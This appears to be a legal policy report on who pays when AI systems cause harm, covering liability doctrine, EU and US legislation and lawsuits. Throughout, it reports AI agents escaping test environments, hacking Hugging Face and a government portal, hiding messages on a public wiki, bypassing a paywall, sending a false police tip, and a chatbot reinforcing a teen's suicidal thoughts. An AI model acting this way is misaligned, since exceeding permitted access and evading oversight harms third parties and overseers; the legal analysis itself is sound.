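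Similar claims have failed on the third factor. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, near Chicago, and the clean-up cost the railway almost $1 million. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it. He reasoned that careful maintenance and inspection of the car would have prevented the leak, so negligence was an adequate rule.

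OpenAI could use Posner's reasoning, and a complaint against it may help. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. This makes OpenAI look careless, but it also implies that proper oversight would have prevented the attack. A plaintiff who wants strict liability has to argue that agents will sometimes escape from well-run tests too. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents, and similar ones at Anthropic and Google, might reflect either a risk that care cannot remove or an industry that has not been careful enough.

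A plaintiff could make both arguments in one lawsuit, since American courts allow alternative claims. But van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts as quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. A state legislature could add one faster, and could define it as the training and testing of models above a certain level of hacking ability rather than as "AI". That would leave fitness bookings under the ordinary rules.

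### Difficulties with strict liability

Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. Most of the known harm from runaway agents is of the latter kind. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists cases in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government health portal. None of these involved a bodily injury or a broken machine. Courts could extend the doctrine, most easily where an intrusion shuts down a hospital's equipment and injures a patient. For other cases, a legislature would have to make the cost of restoring data and computers recoverable by law.

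Strict liability does not make causation easier to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that the thief used AI. Courts may also decide that a criminal's misuse was unforeseeable, and that the developer therefore did not legally cause the harm. Some American states have protected gun makers from claims over criminal misuse even when the misuse was foreseeable.

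Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, writes that strict liability could have the side effects of curtailing open-source AI and pushing AI companies to move into their customers' businesses. Open-weight developers have good reason to worry, because they may earn nothing from a model, cannot switch off dangerous copies and cannot add expected damages to a price of zero. But these difficulties don't help the people the model might hurt, and a large company that gives away a model to strengthen its other businesses can afford to pay. Under traditional doctrine, many open-weight developers would escape strict liability anyway, because courts seldom apply it to dangerous objects that have left the maker's hands. Developers that keep their models on their own servers would remain liable, which could encourage companies to release the weights of their riskier models and so be bad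 for safety.

Whether developer liability would threaten customers' businesses depends on prices. Suppose a software company pays a developer $1 million a year for a model and earns $3 million, after that fee, from a medical service built on it. If the developer becomes liable for $2 million of expected harm, it can raise its fee to $3 million, and the software company still earns $1 million. This works only if the developer can tell careful customers from careless ones. Otherwise it has to charge everyone for the average risk, and the careful customers may leave. The developer may then find it simpler to offer the medical service itself, under its own supervision. Patients might be safer, but a few developers would control more of the economy. Holding careless customers liable instead of the developer would reduce its incentive to take over their business.

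Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for deployers as an open question. They argue that it would become an obstacle to using agents at all if deployers lacked practical ways to manage and insure their exposure.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has settled some of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software comes on a device or runs in the cloud.

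Suppose an AI agent wipes a family's photo archive, and recovering the pictures costs €400. The 1985 law didn't clearly cover software, didn't mention data and excluded property damage below €500. The new directive covers the loss of data not used for professional purposes, with no minimum. It also covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property.

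The family does not have to prove carelessness, but it still has to prove a defect, meaning that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. When judging this, the court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive helps the family with the evidence in several steps:

1. If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
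2. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It presumes the same if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

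The developer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. AI developers will probably rely on this defence when a model behaves in an entirely new way. It will help them little when an agent hacks a system or deletes files, because agents have already done both in public view. Member states may exclude the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old law.

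Also under the directive, if a company builds a medical app on another company's model and a defect in the model injures a patient, both companies are jointly and severally liable. The model's developer is not liable if the fault lay in the app's design. An update or continued learning can be a substantial modification of the kind that makes a company liable as a manufacturer. The changed system then counts as newly placed on the market, so a model released in 2025 could come under the new law after a large enough update. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that puts it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

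These rules would not have helped Hugging Face or the fitness studio, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes property used solely for business. They would not cover the displaced customer's $25 either. OpenAI's research prototype had also never been on the market. The directive therefore protects consumers and injured bystanders much better than it protects businesses, which have suffered most of the known damage from runaway agents.

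An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass them. Some may be late. France did not implement the 1985 directive until 1998, ten years after the deadline. A victim in a country without the new law cannot simply rely on the directive against a private company. The courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and sometimes the victim can seek compensation from the state instead.

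The European Commission had planned a second law for many of the people the directive leaves out. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have kept national negligence rules but made them easier to use. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, if a company had broken a relevant duty of care, presumed that the breach caused an AI system's harmful output. Consumers, businesses and victims of discrimination could all have relied on these rules. According to AI Standard of Care's *EU AI Act Liability*, the Commission dropped the proposal from its programme in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and confirmed the withdrawal that October. A European company in Hugging Face's position now depends on its own country's rules of evidence.

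### The first test cases

Three lawsuits over runaway agents are before a California court, and none is an ordinary claim for damages by a victim. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September 2026 under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone to access them. In some ways this is harder to prove than negligence, because carelessness isn't enough. California bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but the plaintiff must still prove knowledge.

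The nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the suit's aim as preventing further attacks. But the statute it relies on also lets the owner of a hacked computer recover the cost of checking it for damage, so Hugging Face could use a win for the nonprofit as a model for its own claim.

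California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or, in this case, safe computer networks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. In the complaint, he also makes almost all of the fairness argument, that people who use connected computers should not "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

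Public nuisance claims have succeeded against manufacturers in California before. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million towards removing lead paint from homes, after courts found that they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered hacking, which go back nearly a decade according to the complaint, could similarly help show that it knew of the danger.

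California wants an injunction against OpenAI, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, although it could count affected users instead. The state also seeks an order to surrender profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), which could cost far more. Hugging Face might still receive little, because restitution under the unfair competition law usually returns money that the defendant took from the victim, and OpenAI took none. A company spokesman replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

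The third suit concerns the whole industry. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Hardly anyone lost money in such incidents, so damages claims would be nearly worthless and an injunction is the more useful remedy.

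The law on whether AI is a product is developing faster in cases about chatbots and their users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot her 14-year-old son had been using before he killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Plaintiffs since then have tended to combine several legal claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads design defects and missing warnings as both strict product liability and negligence. In June, Florida's attorney general brought a suit over ChatGPT that combined negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT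 public safety risks* (2026).

A California judge has grouped many of the private claims as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One plaintiff, First County Bank, represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. She was a third party and the harm was physical, so her estate's claim avoids two of the difficulties that Hugging Face would face. The estate still has to prove that the chatbot led to her death, and not only her son's illness.

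*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court attributed the summaries to Google, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities", which is close to the idea that whoever profits from an activity should answer for it. A warning to users would not help a person whom a summary falsely accuses of a crime, because other people read the summary.

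Schneier, a security expert, estimates that Google's summaries contain 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower, and most errors harm nobody. But liability for the harmful ones could still make the feature much more expensive. Schneier would welcome the pressure on Google to make such errors rare.

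New Jersey may go further than any of these courts. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes Assembly Bill A5607, which would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It would apply to businesses that offer a chatbot as well as to its developer. A committee approved the bill on October 19, 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention. It then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, where it was still pending in mid-November. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine providers $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct but, unlike A5607, would give them a defence if they had made reasonable efforts.

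A5607 would give the strongest protection to people who chose to use a chatbot. The man who wanted a place in the fitness class could sue without proving negligence if his chatbot injured him, but the studio would still have to prove it or bring another claim.

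## Lawsuits, regulation or protection from lawsuits

A lawsuit for damages can begin only after somebody has suffered a loss. With regulation, a government tells companies beforehand which precautions to take, and can punish a company that ignores the rules even if no accident follows. Politicians disagree about whether AI needs both, and some want to protect developers from lawsuits if they meet safety conditions.

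### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, whose economic model of liability and care was described earlier, compared liability with regulation in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He argued that the better system depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

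Liability has an advantage over regulation because developers know far more about their own models than any government agency does. A regulator that orders a precaution has to know what it costs and how much harm it prevents, whereas liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers. Weil adds that strict rules require political agreement on how dangerous AI is, and there is no such agreement, whereas courts can wait and make companies pay for the harm that occurs.

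But this works only if the developer's own estimate of the risk is about right. The $20 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 4% to 1%. A developer that believes its system is ten times safer than it is will expect the safeguard to save only $6 million, and will not buy it, even if it would certainly have to pay for every accident. By comparing incidents across the industry, a regulator can also learn things that no single developer knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, proposed another way to assess the risk at a US Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Hobbhahn wants Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers with an employee's access test models throughout their development.

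Regulation works better than lawsuits when an accident could cost more than the company owns. A developer with $500 million could pay only a quarter of a $2 billion loss. The safeguard would reduce the developer's expected damages by $15 million a year, less than the $20 million cost, so the developer would not adopt it. The largest developers could pay for an accident of this size, but not for a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help. A rule requiring the safeguard works regardless of how much the developer owns, provided that inspectors check for compliance.

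Regulation also works better than liability when companies expect to escape lawsuits, which is easy if victims can't tell whose runaway agent harmed them. In the fitness studio example, the developer's agents commit 200 intrusions a year that cost the victims $10 million, and a $3 million filter would stop them. If the victims who identify the developer and sue account for only a fifth of the losses, the developer pays $2 million and has no financial reason to install the filter. The government could order it to install the filter or to notify the victims. If notification raised the share to half, the developer would owe $5 million and would install the filter without being ordered to. Such a reporting rule makes liability work better, which is a reason not to treat regulation and liability as alternatives.

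Whether liability or regulation costs less to run depends on whom it covers. Courts spend nothing until somebody sues, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. Liability is therefore the cheaper way to govern millions of deployers, most of which will never have a serious accident. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable ones, so inspecting them costs little compared with the harm those models could cause. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to deal with many small losses. If each of the 200 intrusions led to a suit with $40,000 in combined legal fees, the two sides would spend $8 million to transfer $10 million in compensation.

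For frontier developers, the knowledge test favours liability and the other tests favour at least some regulation. Shavell concluded that society should use both in such cases. Rules set a minimum for companies that could not pay damages or would never face a lawsuit, and liability gives the others a reason to do more. The rules can then be looser than they would need to be alone. He also warned against excusing a company from liability because it had followed the rules, since companies would then do no more than the rules required.

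### The White House's case for existing law

Donald Trump's administration would rather rely on lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

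On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. A duty to disclose is a safety rule, and Shavell's test of whether those who cause harm could escape lawsuits gives a good reason for one. But the warning included no penalty, and nine days earlier the law professor Paul Ohm had told senators that existing law did not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or a hostile power exploits them.

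The administration has also tried to limit developers' liability. Its March 20 policy framework recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). According to The Fulcrum, the framework also urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability, which could produce excessive lawsuits, and opposed a new federal agency for AI. The two positions are compatible if developers answer for what their agents do unprompted, but not for crimes that users commit with them. This distinction would be hard to apply when a user tells an agent to get a place in a class "whatever it takes".

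Existing law may also be too weak for the job the White House gives it. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned in Stanciuc's article that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told senators that existing law would work well in some respects but would do too little to deter criminal misuse, and that courts might be slow to adapt. Ohm is more hopeful about judges. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he praised the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, because it can fit old principles to new situations. But he also asked Congress for new legislation, including strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents.

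### Bills that would extend liability

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law itself. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three ways:

- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
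- An operator would face both if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.
- The US attorney general and the state attorneys general could prosecute developers and operators.

The existing act lets some victims recover the cost of restoring data and the income they lose while a service is down, if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. If victims could use the new provisions in the same way, the fitness studio could claim its whole $50,000 without persuading a court that its records were property. The studio would still have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable, which makes the bill closer to negligence than to strict liability.

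Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would remove that requirement. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, who would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, shows how such a rule could work. Weil, who helped design it, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that this would be a tort (a wrong for which a court can award damages) if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. If the tort requires a certain state of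 mind, the court would presume the agent had it whenever the court would infer that state of mind from the same behavior in a person.

| Proposal | Status | What someone suing a developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 1, 2026 | A hacking agent, and safeguards that were not reasonable |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 | Harm by the developer's agent, but no carelessness |
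| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | A defect, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | A text for legislators to adopt | Catastrophic harm by a frontier model, but no defect |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Accounts differ on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. The news release carried by Targeted News Service says that the senators "announced" it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as already introduced, while LaCasse, writing a day later, describes only a plan to introduce it. Trahan's release, also carried by Targeted News Service, calls the CLAIM Act a discussion draft, meaning a text for comment. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

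The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers only catastrophes, for which it would make every frontier developer in the chain jointly and severally liable. This would spare developers strict liability for everyday errors, but it would apply the strictest rule to the losses that companies are least able to pay. The AI LEAD Act would help with a different problem, developers beyond the reach of American courts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making its system available there. Victims would then know where to send a lawsuit, though collecting the money could still be difficult.

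Hawley supports regulation as well as liability. He is sponsoring a bill under which the Department of Energy would set up a programme to test advanced AI, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, supports it. Other Democrats at the September hearing wanted mandatory standards too. The day before the hearing, leading AI companies had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim replied that the country could not rely on voluntary promises.

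OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that governments should require developers, deployers and even users to secure the systems they control. Politico reported that, since the break-in at Hugging Face, Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a framework could widen a company's duty to pay or cap it if the company meets certain conditions, and victims would fare very differently under the two versions.

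### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would offer one to developers whose systems doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. If a doctor relied on an AI system that recommended the wrong dose, and the patient suffered a $3 million injury, the act could protect the developer from liability, provided it had met the conditions.

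1. Before releasing the system, the developer must publish a technical description of the model and a statement of how it should behave. It must also tell professionals about known weaknesses, and keep this information up to date.
2. If it has done so, the patient cannot sue it over the system's error. The protection does not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.
3. The patient can still sue the doctor for malpractice. If the doctor was careless and has $1 million of insurance and few other assets, the patient bears most of the remaining $2 million.
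4. If the doctor checked the recommendation properly and the error was too subtle to notice, the malpractice claim fails and the patient bears the whole $3 million.

According to NBC News, Lummis defends this arrangement by arguing that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for their advice and decisions. The argument is good when a professional can easily catch the error, because the professional can then prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but it is weak for hidden errors, which only the developer could have prevented. The conditions also concern disclosure, and a company can accurately describe a weakness without fixing it.

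Some state proposals tie protection to a company's conduct instead. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* mentions safe harbours for companies that follow a recognised guide to risk management, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. This is better than rewarding disclosure alone, but Shavell's warning still applies. Suppose a guide requires the $20 million safeguard, which cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident to 1%. The developer then discovers a second safeguard, not in the guide, that costs $5 million and would cut the chance to 0.5%, preventing $10 million of expected harm. A developer that is still liable would buy it, but one in a safe harbour would save the $5 million and leave third parties to bear $20 million of expected harm a year instead of $10 million.

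As originally drafted, SB 3444, an Illinois bill from early 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for very large harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety plans and reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Relatives of people killed in such an accident could not have recovered damages from a developer that was merely careless, although people injured in smaller accidents still could have.

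Safe harbours offer companies certainty. Suppliers of implant materials left their market partly because they could not estimate what they might owe, whereas a developer that knows the conditions for protection can at least calculate the cost of meeting them. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats protection from lawsuits as an incentive for companies to accept audits and disclosure. A legislature could also offer less protection. It could shield companies that comply from punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and serve to punish, but leave them liable for the loss itself. Or it could require victims to prove carelessness where strict liability would otherwise apply. Either way, victims would give up less than under full protection, and developers would keep some reason to look for safeguards beyond those required.

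### Preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state law. Americans bring most injury claims under state law, so Congress can abolish such claims through preemption without mentioning immunity.

For makers of medical products, protection from lawsuits depends heavily on the wording of federal law. In 1996 a catheter burst in a patient, Charles Riegel, during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal law barred his family's main claims against the maker, Medtronic, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale and the law on devices has a clause overriding state requirements that differ from federal ones. A year later, the court let Diana Levine keep a $6.7 million award against the drug company Wyeth for an injection that led to the loss of part of her arm. The agency had approved the drug's label too, but Congress had included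 no such clause for prescription drugs.

The AI proposals fall at different points between these two cases. Ball's draft statute would give developers one national set of rules on how to design, train and release models, but would preserve the states' common law and consumer protection, so an injured person could still sue for negligence. The AI LEAD Act would create federal product liability claims and let states offer stronger protection, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers and override certain state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it may still leave considerable room for state law.

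A draft that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte in June 2026 is less clear about lawsuits. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". An ordinary negligence claim would probably survive, because negligence law applies to everyone. A law such as Rhode Island's SB 358 would be more likely to be blocked, because it singles out developers. Without such a law, the victims of the phishing agent would have to prove that the developer had omitted a specific precaution, and would bear the loss themselves if they could not. One safety group considers the draft too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

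Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, shows how a company could weaken both regulation and lawsuits at once. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government would have to prove such a risk to a court before it could block a model, according to The Next Web, and the bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That wording will matter to victims, who will have more need of any state claims that remain if it becomes harder for the government to stop a dangerous model.

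Weil would accept federal liability rules, but he argues that differences between state rules matter little under strict liability, because it doesn't prescribe precautions that could vary between states. States could still differ on who counts as a developer and which losses victims can recover.

### The split in the European Parliament

Europeans are arguing about whether to restore an AI liability law in addition to existing regulation. On October 22, 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules to replace the directive the Commission had withdrawn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, who said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative: "We call it cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act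 was already a full rulebook and that her opponents were "screaming for more regulation".

Kokalari's objection overlooks the difference between the two kinds of law. The AI Act sets rules for companies and lets authorities fine them, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. It can therefore prevent some accidents without helping the people injured in the others. Van Sparrentak's comparison has a weakness too, because the EU's new product rules already treat software that injures a consumer much like a charger that does. But she also asked for a law covering the testing and development of AI, and such a law could apply to a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

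### A lawsuit to halt development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed the industry-wide suit mentioned earlier. Instead of damages, they want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, which legislators have not done. They cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, as Claims Journal reported that month.

A court order to stop development avoids the two problems that favour regulation over damages. If the order prevents a catastrophe, it does not matter whether the companies could pay for one or whether a victim could trace it to them. The order's main weakness is that the judge may lack the knowledge to set its terms. The judge would have to decide which models are too dangerous and what would make it safe to resume, with no technical staff and with evidence mostly from the two sides, whereas a judge awarding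 damages only has to measure a loss that has already happened. The order would also bind only these companies, so Chinese developers could continue.

The nonprofits first face legal obstacles. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it spent responding to the practice, so the nonprofits may qualify. Californian judges can also decline such a case if it would draw them into complicated economic policy, as a halt to frontier AI certainly would. A narrower order, such as one requiring the companies to report escaped agents within days and let outsiders inspect their test environments, would demand much less of the judge. It would also help future victims find out whom to sue.

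## Companies that cannot pay what they owe

A court can order a developer to pay $2 billion, but the victims can collect no more than the developer owns. A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is called judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters it.

Shavell gave the problem its standard form in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Under strict liability, a company that can pay for any accident keeps x + p(x)L, its spending on care plus the expected harm, as low as possible. If its assets A are smaller than the loss L, an accident costs it only A, so it minimises

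x + p(x)A

instead. The $20 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, so it is worth 3% of A to such a company. This is why the developer with $500 million, which would save only $15 million, did without it. A developer would need about $667 million in assets before the safeguard paid for itself.

Shavell also found that negligence works better than strict liability when companies are short of money. A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, so the safeguard saves it the full 4% of A.

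| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Buys the safeguard? | Saving under negligence | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $12 million | No | $16 million | No |
| $600 million | $18 million | No | $24 million | Yes |
| $800 million | $24 million | Yes | $32 million | Yes |
| $2 billion | $60 million | Yes | $80 million | Yes |

A developer with between $500 million and $667 million buys the safeguard only under a negligence rule. This is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability for mid-sized companies, but only if the court knows that reasonable care included the safeguard.

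A lack of assets can also lead a company to take on work that a richer one would avoid. Strict liability kept the developer in the earlier example out of medical diagnosis, which would have brought in $35 million a year but cost $40 million. A developer with only $500 million in assets could skip the safeguard, expect to pay $20 million a year in damages and make a profit of $15 million. Third parties would lose an average of $80 million a year and recover a quarter of it.

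Such a developer also has no financial reason to limit the size of an accident. Suppose an emergency shutdown system costs $1 million a year and would cut the damage from $2 billion to $1 billion. It would reduce the expected harm by $40 million a year, but an accident would still cost the developer its $500 million.

### Keeping a company small on purpose

Some owners deliberately make their companies judgment-proof. Since owners can lose only what they invested, a group worth $50 billion can move its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns $100 million. The safeguard is then worth only $3 million a year to the group, even if the same engineers do the same work in the same building.

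Courts can sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they usually require some abuse, such as mixing the company's money with the owner's. William Carlton allegedly ran a New York taxi business through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance per cab. After one of the cabs ran over a pedestrian, New York's highest court held in 1966 that splitting up a business this way was not enough to make the owner personally liable.

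In 1990, the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated how common such arrangements were by comparing American industries that exposed workers to more or fewer carcinogens, before and after lawsuits over such hazards increased. By their estimate, the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small companies in the country by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Hazardous industries may also have broken up for other reasons, so their evidence is less certain than that of the taxi case, where the purpose was fairly plain.

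Limited liability also has benefits. Without it, investors would have to worry about how each company was run and whether the other shareholders could pay their part, and few savers would own shares in hundreds of companies. People who do business with a limited company can also protect themselves. A bank, for example, can charge more interest or ask the owner for a guarantee. Strangers harmed by the company can do neither, so the usual defence of limited liability is much stronger for debts to lenders than for harm to strangers.

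### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app on which people talk with AI characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. By March 2023 it was valued at more than a billion dollars and had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

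Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, eight months after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Her product liability complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Other families also sued, filing three federal suits in September 2025 alone (Law360, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*).

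The May 2025 ruling that let Garcia's product liability claims proceed also kept Google in the case. Judge Anne Conway accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, and for aiding and abetting Character.AI, if Garcia proved what she alleged. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app. The ruling mattered to the families because Google could pay almost any award, and Character.AI, a start-up, could not.

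In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google agreed to license Character.AI's technology and hired back its founders and dozens of other employees in a $2.7 billion deal, without buying the company. The New York Times reported that about $2.5 billion would go to buying out the shareholders, and that Shazeer alone stood to receive between $750 million and $1 billion. Investors who had bought in at the 2023 valuation therefore made about two and a half times their money. Character Technologies kept the app, its users and most of the legal risk. If Google had merged the company into itself, it would have taken on the company's liabilities.

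In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, and Jones reports that Garcia's case formally ended in October. On January 8 Kentucky sued Character.AI in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants alongside the company. Other states were also investigating the company. They had tried and failed to agree terms with it, according to a court notice that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises.

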